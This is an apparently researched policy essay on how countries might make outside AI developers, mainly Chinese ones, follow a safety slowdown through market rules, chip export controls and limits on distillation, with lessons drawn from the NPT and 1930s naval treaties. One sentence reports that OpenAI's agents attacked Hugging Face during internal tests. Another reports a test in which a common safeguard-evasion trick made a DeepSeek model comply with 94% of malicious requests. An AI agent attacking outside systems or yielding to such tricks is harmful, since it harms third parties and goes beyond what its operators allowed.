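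Beijing might also forbid its companies to hand unreleased models to an American organisation that works with national security agencies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Chinese developers would probably find it easier to accept a test in a third country, such as Singapore, if members agreed to recognise the result.

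Altman's offer would do little to tempt a Chinese developer. OpenAI and Anthropic already decline to sell their services in China, and leading Chinese companies have capable models of their own. The offer would matter more to countries that build no frontier models, because they might agree to keep untested Chinese models out in return for reliable access to American ones. Axios describes access to models and markets as the forum's leverage over countries and companies.

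Washington has made that promise of reliable access harder to believe. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide, and customers waited about two weeks to regain access, according to TechCentral. The same article says Hassabis's plan gives African governments no say in which models reach their markets. A government that could suddenly lose American AI has a good reason to keep a Chinese alternative available.

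LaForge and Orr's plan would be more even-handed because it would make the same demands of American and Chinese companies. Its weakness is that the participating countries need the technology. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it unrealistic to pursue such leverage and says safety advocates in these countries should work on using AI well at home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends a modest joint effort that preserves choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower.

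The objection is strongest against a single country acting alone. If Brazil banned both American and Chinese models, its companies would suffer far more than OpenAI or Alibaba. The European Union, India and Japan together would be hard for any developer to ignore, but they would have to agree on a standard and keep to it despite complaints from their own businesses. They could start with demands that cost developers little, such as a few days of independent testing, before asking for an expensive slowdown.

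In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start a scheme to certify jurisdictions and use trade rules to bring in the rest. Countries that wanted certification would have to ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The scheme would put the most pressure on Beijing, because if it refused to join, every Chinese exporter that used domestic AI could suffer.

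That ban would be very hard to carry out against China, which exports more than $3 trillion of goods a year. Members could fairly easily identify a camera that contains a Chinese model, but not a shirt from a factory that uses one to schedule shifts. Banning both would disrupt much of members' own trade and invite retaliation. A ban limited to AI services and products that contain a model would be more credible, but it would hurt China less.

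Members would have to convince China that compliance would open their markets. American developers would gain if cheap Chinese competitors disappeared, so China would have reason to believe a threat to exclude its companies and to doubt a promise to admit them. A Chinese company that expected Washington to find new grounds for excluding it would have no reason to pay for the tests. The promise would be more credible if American models had to pass the same tests, which no federal law yet requires.

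### Where a market rule stops

A market rule puts little pressure on a developer that publishes its weights. A user in Paris or Chicago can get a copy without anyone selling anything across a border, and TechCentral notes that no authority can recall weights after publication. When an American cloud company hosts a free Chinese model, the customer pays the cloud company and the developer often gets nothing. In the earlier example, the developer's profit from member markets could therefore be close to zero, and exclusion would cost it almost nothing, however many people there used its model.

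Chinese developers also have large markets outside any likely Western group. China's official internet survey counted 515 million generative AI users in the country in mid-2025. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had about 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia, and between 11% and 14% in several African countries. These estimates cover only one developer and measure use, which brings in little revenue when the product is free.

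Chinese models are popular with software developers on the American marketplace OpenRouter, so banning them would probably affect many customers in the West. It would also raise those customers' costs, since they often choose these models for their low prices. Nguyen and colleagues likewise expect American models to compete abroad with cheaper alternatives built to other countries' standards.

Governments outside the group would need something in return for giving up those savings. Following the example of the ozone treaty's fund, members could subsidise safe models for poorer countries that joined, or pay for the staff and computers to test models locally. This would do more to shrink the market for untested models than further warnings about their dangers, but American taxpayers might resent paying for other countries' AI.

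A market rule also misses models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese or American company could use an untested model to speed up its own research for months before it offered anything for sale, or never sell the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that governments build for military or intelligence use, which would leave another set of powerful models outside the rules.

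### Regulating the companies in between

Member governments can still regulate the businesses that bring a foreign model to its users. South Korea showed in 2025 that this can change a Chinese developer's behaviour. Its privacy regulator found problems with how DeepSeek handled personal data, and in February the company suspended new downloads from the country's app stores. It revised its privacy policy and restored downloads in April. However, South Koreans could still use DeepSeek's website during the suspension, and revising a privacy policy is a much smaller concession than delaying a frontier model.

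Cloud companies are a promising target for a rule on open-weight models. The largest of these models need several expensive chips to run, so most customers rent access from a host. A government could require hosts in its territory to offer only models that had passed the common tests. It could put the same condition on marketplaces such as OpenRouter, and on banks, hospitals and public agencies that buy AI services. A company that wanted insurance or a government contract might then avoid an untested model even where the law allowed it.

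Such a rule could work much as the FATF's lists do. Once a model's weights are public, testers do not need the developer's permission, and the American and British institutes have already tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They could publish a list of models that failed, and regulators could make hosts and buyers responsible for checking it. Banks take the FATF's lists seriously partly because they fear penalties from their own supervisors, so hosts and buyers would need to face similar penalties for ignoring a list of AI models. The list would also need frequent updates, since anyone can alter an open-weight model and release it under a new name.

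These controls would do more to protect members than to change Chinese developers' behaviour. A hospital would be less likely to install an unsafe model, and a criminal would find it harder to rent one from a reputable cloud company. A developer would lose some influence abroad, but it might not change how it trained its next model if it earned nothing from those users. An attacker could still avoid businesses that members regulate by running a downloaded copy on private machines or renting one from a host outside the group.

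## Can export controls on chips hold outside developers back?

Export controls on chips can hold outside developers back, probably by months rather than years. They affect even developers that give their models away, because those developers still need compute to train them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them, and Chinese developers have had to work with much less compute than American ones. But the controls don't require outsiders to make their models safer. If governments wanted to use the controls to enforce a Basel-style agreement, they would have to offer chips to countries that accepted the rules, and China would have good reasons to hesitate to accept that offer.

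### Why so few suppliers can cut off a developer

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and it cannot legally sell them to China (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. The critical chip companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of friendly governments can control the supply. Only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so governments can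 restrict these chips without interfering with phones or cars. A stockpile also doesn't stay useful for long, because each new generation of chips is faster.

Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so a Taiwanese factory needs permission from Washington to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese company. In January 2025 the United States extended the same reasoning to AI models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the weights of a powerful closed model could fall under American controls if a foreign data centre had produced them with controlled chips.

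### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, and has been closing gaps in them since. The original test depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for China. A year after issuing the controls, the bureau began to measure a chip's processing power relative to its size instead. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the bureau also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop companies there from passing chips on. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

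The Biden administration's last big step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies that were exempt. Many other countries, including American partners such as Poland and India, faced a cap. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it had no replacement ready.

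That decision seems to have accidentally opened a gap. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed an older restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For about a year, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which nobody could legally send to China. The bureau issued guidance against such sales on May 31, 2026.

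Policy on direct sales to China was also erratic. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). That December it approved sales of the far more powerful H200 for a 25% share. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming it would refuse such exports and began to review them case by case. Conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments to China to half the number sold for use in the United States.

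Congress is close to passing tighter export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the sponsors of three bills won the last committee chairman's approval they needed to add them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips. Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies about the tools that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell to China, then impose US controls on those companies.

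In January, a House committee approved an AI chip export bill by 42 votes to 2 over the objections of White House adviser David Sacks, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had given technical help with drafting the three bills but had not endorsed them.

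### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this business. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China, or owned from there, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To find a chip's score, the bureau multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on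 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

A cluster of 758 H100s is too small to train a frontier model. If it ran for 90 days at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A Chinese developer could still use it for experiments or for serving customers. The developer couldn't rent ten such clusters and link them, because linked data centres are counted together.

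The rule relies on suppliers to do much of the checking, as money-laundering rules rely on banks. A chip seller must collect evidence about its customer's customers, including who owns them. If a data centre won't provide that evidence, the bureau presumes the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers data centres that use controlled chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

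The rule does not cover chips in American data centres because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company could still try to rent compute in Virginia. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to say that export law did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed that bill in January 2026, and the AI Overwatch Act now includes remote-access provisions that could settle the question.

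Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's effect on Chinese models therefore won't be clear until well into 2027.

### How much have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

At the end of 2025 China held roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, based on combining two estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total near 2 million. The world had more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, so they could use more compute than China held.

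The smuggling estimate is uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but there is now little doubt that large-scale smuggling occurs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that Huang told senators on December 3 he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China.

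Chinese factories are far from filling the gap. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a separate analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

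The best evidence that the shortage hurts comes from Chinese developers. Soon after Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, it publicly admitted that the service was very slow. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations says the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. This is one anonymous account of an internal forecast, and the new rule doesn't cut off all overseas compute. But Moonshot has reportedly looked for compute in Europe, which it would have little reason to do if Chinese chips could easily replace what it rents.

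Controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Kimi K2 beat some American rivals on tests of coding and scientific knowledge, and Kimi K3 came close to the best American models a year later. Huang cites such progress to argue that restrictions haven't slowed China. His argument is weakened by the fact that many Chinese developers used rented chips and some may have used smuggled ones, so their success is partly evidence of weak enforcement. But the models also show that good researchers can do a lot with limited compute, and tighter enforcement wouldn't remove that ability.

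Developers are starting to train on Chinese chips too. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems around its processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can work reliably through a long training run. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but he expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

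Many of the sources on this question have money at stake. Anthropic has urged Congress to keep chips from China, and it competes with Chinese developers for customers. It also buys huge amounts of compute, so it could gain if Chinese companies were not bidding for the same chips. Nvidia has lobbied against restrictions, and it earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China and nearby markets in the three months to October 2026. Feith has no obvious commercial interest but worked on technology policy in the Trump White House and supports stricter controls. Sources on several sides provide good evidence of China's chip shortage. It is much less certain how many months the shortage has set China back, and Anthropic's forecast that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months deserves particular caution.

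### Stopping the copying as well

Limits on distillation affect a later stage of development than limits on compute. Pretraining needs a great deal of compute, while another company's model is most useful as a cheap source of examples for the training that follows. Chan therefore expects defences against distillation to delay updates to existing models first, and limits on compute to delay the next flagship models.

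New limits on compute and improved American safeguards against distillation may already be affecting Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. The company missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the improved safeguards, according to one of The Business Times' sources. The compute limits could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

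No company can stop distillation alone. As OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. If the report is right, a common standard would help, since all four American companies have signed the White House Accord and could agree to detect and block the same accounts. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, another bill before Congress, would have the government identify foreign distillers and share its findings with American developers.

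### What chip controls would add to a slowdown

In the earlier illustration, the outsider moved at 0.6 + 0.4 × the leaders' pace, where 0.6 was the progress it made independently. Suppose chip controls cut that independent part to 0.3 while signatories ran at half speed:

0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5

The outsider would then move at the same pace as the signatories, and an eight-month lead would stay at eight months. Signatories could continue the slowdown for as long as the controls had this effect.

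Moonshot's forecast implies an even larger cut if each release brings the same improvement as before. But a company that waits a year may make a larger improvement in its next release, and other Chinese developers depend less on overseas chips.

A fixed shortage would not be enough either. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds a little over three months to the American lead. To take away 0.3 months of outside developers' progress every month, the advantage would have to double about every eleven months. The forecast that Huawei's output will halve relative to Nvidia's in a year is close to that rate, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Signatories would also have to slow down by some means other than freezing their own compute, because a freeze would stop their advantage from growing.

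Even if the controls did all this, they would not require any developer in China to test its models for dangerous skills, contain its agents or keep dangerous weights private. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which, when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

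A shortage of chips may encourage developers to publish their weights. Mint suggests that Chinese companies favour open release partly because it lets foreign hosts serve users whom the companies lack the chips to serve themselves. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers had begun to keep their best models private, so this motive may be weakening, although Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. To the extent that export controls encourage open release, they widen the enforcement gap.

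### Offering chips to countries that accept the rules

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that followed agreed safeguards. A country that refused the safeguards at first could get chips later by complying. A new International AI Agency would help set the safeguards and check whether each country met them. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries under international safeguards.

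Belfield would build the agreement in stages. First, six large companies that make or buy advanced chips would report every transfer to a registry. Auditors would then check the records and visit a random selection of suppliers and data centres. Later, chipmakers would add features that help confirm where a chip is or stop it from working in a large cluster without permission. Participating countries would not withhold chips from those outside the agreement until the last stage. The whole process could take years or decades, which is a serious drawback if developers reach the most dangerous capabilities within a few years.

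The bargain would correct the main weakness of the present controls by giving outsiders a reason to make their AI safer. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want large numbers of American chips and have few alternatives, so the offer would probably work on them, though Belfield expects them to resent it. China is much harder to persuade. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin without it, because of the wider rivalry, Chinese anger at the existing controls and American fears of espionage.

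The offer's value to Beijing depends on how many chips China can get without accepting it. As long as smugglers supply a third of China's compute and Chinese developers rent more abroad, Beijing has little need to submit to inspection. The November rule and better tracking would make the offer more attractive. If Moonshot really had to wait a year between flagship models, regaining access would be well worth a few weeks of safety tests.

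The H200 offer suggests that access to more chips might not be enough to bring China into an agreement. Washington offered to let China buy H200s without agreeing to any common AI safety standard, yet China had received none by April 2026. Feith thinks this may reflect Chinese resistance as much as strict American licensing. Some officials in Beijing may have wanted to make developers use Huawei's chips, while others may have been waiting for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes. A Secure Chips Agreement would therefore have to offer something better than the H200, and China would have to accept foreign checks in return.

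Beijing would also have to trust the supplier. The United States reversed its ban on the H20 in three months, and it could restore such a ban just as quickly. Chips that stop working without a foreign government's permission would increase the risk of being cut off. A Chinese developer that gave up Huawei's systems for Nvidia's might lose its compute in the next trade dispute, even if it had followed every safety rule.

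The bargain would require the United States to give up some of its lead. Based on figures for the end of 2025, selling China chips equivalent to a million H100s would increase China's compute by half. Going by the Institute for Progress's estimate, that would reduce the US lead by about two months. This could be a good trade for real inspections of Chinese laboratories, but Congress seems to be moving the other way. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the chips China would most want for at least 18 months, so a president who wanted to offer them would first need Congress to make an exception.

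A bargain with a company looks more feasible than one with a country. Under the November rule, the bureau decides case by case whether a data centre abroad may serve a Chinese developer. It could let Moonshot rent a large cluster in Europe on condition that an independent institute test Kimi K4 before release. The chips would stay outside China, and the bureau could end the arrangement if Moonshot broke its promise. Beijing might forbid Moonshot to accept, but Moonshot would have a strong reason to ask for permission.

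### What the controls cost

The controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia and AMD have warned that tighter rules could speed up the growth of a fully domestic industry, and investors seem to expect this. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that shares in the chip designer Moore Threads rose 500% in their market debut in December 2025, and that shares in its rival Cambricon had gained 144% in a year. Feith replies that China pursued self-reliance long before the controls and came to dominate solar panels and batteries without any comparable restrictions. He is right about Beijing's strategy, but the controls also affect companies that would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia. Moonshot, for example, now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. If those processors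 become good enough, Washington will lose its ability to slow Chinese developers, along with its best leverage in negotiations.

China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the United States suspended the change in November, after trade talks with China, and Feith says Beijing had threatened to retaliate. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths and magnets, so the United States has reason to take such threats seriously. An AI agreement that relied on chip controls could lose its main sanction in a trade deal unrelated to AI.

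In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The rules could stop a Chinese developer from giving an unreleased model to foreign testers. They would also let Chinese officials examine some models before export, and Beijing could use that power to enforce a common safety standard if it ever accepted one.

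The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also gave American allies reasons to doubt Washington. A directive issued on June 12 barred anyone who was not an American national from using the models, including foreign employees of American companies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the Union lost that access within days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations, all of them American. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Officials were worried about the models' hacking skills, but the ban also shut out foreign specialists who wanted to use them for defence.

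Chip controls depend on some of the same allies. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China many of the tools it needs to expand chip production, and China will account for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026. The Match Act would have Washington ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to block more of those sales, and impose the controls itself if they refused. Both governments would be more likely to agree if they could count on access to American AI in return.

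## What happened to arms treaties when rivals stayed outside?

Arms treaties have lasted with dangerous states outside them when most members had little need for the weapon in question. They have done worse when members gave up something they needed to match a rival. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still stands although four nuclear-armed countries are outside it. In the 1930s, the naval powers raised the main limit in their treaty within eighteen months of Japan's departure. A pacing agreement on AI looks more like the naval treaties, because a developer that slows down falls behind one that doesn't. A ban on models that help amateurs make biological weapons would be closer to the ban on chemical weapons, since the signatories would give up little that they wanted to keep.

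### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its members believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war, according to the preamble in the UN disarmament office's copy of the text (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. In return, they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

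The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. Countries that stayed out could not block it, and France and China did not join until 1992.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone doubts it. Even so, only nine countries have them today. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

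American alliances partly explain why some countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before their rivals did. Japan ratified it in 1976, sixteen years before China joined, and South Korea ratified it in 1975, ten years before North Korea joined. Both could give up nuclear weapons while a hostile neighbour remained outside the treaty because the United States had promised to defend them. The United States also used that promise as leverage. When South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, American officials warned that it was putting the alliance at risk.

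Ukraine received a weaker promise, which protected it less, when it agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil. The United States, Britain and Russia gave it written assurances but no alliance, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Countries that signed an AI agreement might want protection too, for example against hacking by an outsider's AI agents. A developer can offer them a model that finds flaws in their software, but only a government can promise to retaliate.

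North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left it. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), two diplomats who helped negotiate the treaty, quote its withdrawal clause, which lets a member leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member must give three months' notice and state its reasons. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before the three months ran out. When it announced its withdrawal again on January 10, 2003, it argued that it had already served almost the whole notice period and did not need to give new notice, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

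The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council a month later, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a bomb. North Korea had extracted plutonium from spent fuel that inspectors used to monitor. A notice period helps only if the other members act during it.

### A suppliers' club that works like Basel

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology began to meet the following year and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on export guidelines by consensus. The guidelines aren't binding in international law, and each government applies them through its own export licensing system. The arrangement is structured like a Basel-style agreement, but its purpose is to control what outsiders can buy.

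In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status to open all their nuclear activities to the IAEA before members would sell them reactors or fuel. India refused, and by the mid-2000s its reactors were running well below capacity because it was short of uranium. The controls had made India's nuclear programme slower and more expensive, but they had not stopped it from building a bomb. Pakistan evaded the controls by smuggling parts and using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

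In September 2008, after heavy American pressure, the group exempted India from its main condition. India agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under inspection and to continue its pause in testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Supporters could point to the extra inspections. Critics replied that other countries had given up the bomb to get the same access, and that India now had both the bomb and the access. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

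A suppliers' group for AI chips would face similar pressure. If the United States let a friendly country buy a million chips without accepting the common safety rules, the next buyer would ask for the same terms, and other suppliers would have an excuse to agree.

### Naval limits that could rise

The naval treaties dealt with outsiders more directly. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. The London treaty of 1930 extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy would not accept the new limits. Britain therefore had to limit these smaller ships while two naval powers close to its trade routes did not.

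Christopher Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, says Britain took the risk mainly because it cared more about restraining Japan and keeping America's friendship than about France or Italy, and because it expected to bring those two in later.

The safeguard in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, was Article 21, the "escalator clause". It let a member exceed its limits if new construction by a country not bound by them materially affected the member's security. The member had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

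Suppose Britain raised its destroyer limit of 150,000 tons by 40,000 tons, or 26.7%. The United States, which had the same limit, could also add 40,000 tons, and Japan could add about 28,100 tons to its limit of 105,500. All three fleets would be larger, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

For several years, Britain did not use the clause in response to French and Italian naval building because, Hall writes, it feared destroying the balance with the United States and Japan. In July 1936, Britain gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the United States followed "very reluctantly", and Japan announced that it would keep extra destroyers and submarines.

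Members soon treated the clause as a more general permission. That December, Britain decided to use it to keep five old cruisers as well. The navy minister, Samuel Hoare, cited the worsening international situation to Parliament but named no foreign ship (Hansard, 1936). Japan invoked national defence to keep its extra submarines. According to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, American officials accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security, as long as it used Article 21. This did little harm, because the treaty was about to expire and the three navies were keeping old ships rather than building new ones. But it shows how loosely members can read a safeguard when all of them want looser limits.

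### The escalator in 1938

By then Japan was leaving. In 1934 its navy had demanded drastic changes to the naval limits (Fatton, 2017, *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*). Japan insisted on the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and walked out of talks in January 1936 when they refused, according to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. Its commitments under the earlier treaties ended that December.

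The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan in March 1936, and one of its two provisions for outsiders concerned guns. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limits battleship guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 inches unless Japan and Italy both agreed to the lower figure by April 1937 at the latest. A telegram published by the Office of the Historian, part of the American State Department, describes British plans to press Japan to accept. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next battleships to avoid delay, so it ended up with weaker ships than the Americans, who had waited and could switch to 16-inch guns.

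The other provision was a new escalator clause, Article 25. If an outsider authorised, built or bought a ship beyond the treaty's limits, any member could depart from those limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to state what it wanted to do and why. The members would then consult for three months and try to keep the departures small.

Rumours that Japan was building giant battleships tested the clause. In February 1938 Japan refused a British request for information and assurances about its plans, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). The Japanese ambassador in London then privately asked what assurances would be enough. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that Japan would have had to promise to build nothing beyond the limits, give figures for its largest ships and guns, and warn the others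 of any change. British officials had little hope of an agreement, and none followed.

The members also lacked proof that Japan had an oversized ship. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, admitted in a telegram of March 8, 1938, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one (*The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). France could not confirm the reports either, and it feared what other navies would do once one member departed from the treaty.

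The United States decided to treat Japan's silence as evidence against it. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed telling the other members that the refusal left them no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain and the United States made much the same argument when they invoked the clause, according to *Naval Force*, an April 2 newspaper report on Papers Past. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that.

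The Americans wanted no upper limit. After three months of talks, the members compromised on 45,000 tons, which Hansard (1938) describes as the lowest figure they could agree on. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and Germany accepted the new 45,000-ton limit in a separate agreement. Italy was still outside the treaty when the members relaxed the rule. It joined that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

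The suspicion about Japan was correct, but the members had underestimated the ship. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says that Japan built this class in great secrecy. Even the new limit was far below what Japan was building. That limit lasted until September 1939, when Britain went to war and renounced the naval treaties.

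The escalator clause gave the members an orderly way to relax the original limit when it failed, but did not cause the failure. The clause probably kept their response smaller than the United States would have chosen alone. Hall concludes that the clauses let Britain and America rearm once they wanted to, so the limits did not really hold them back in the 1930s.

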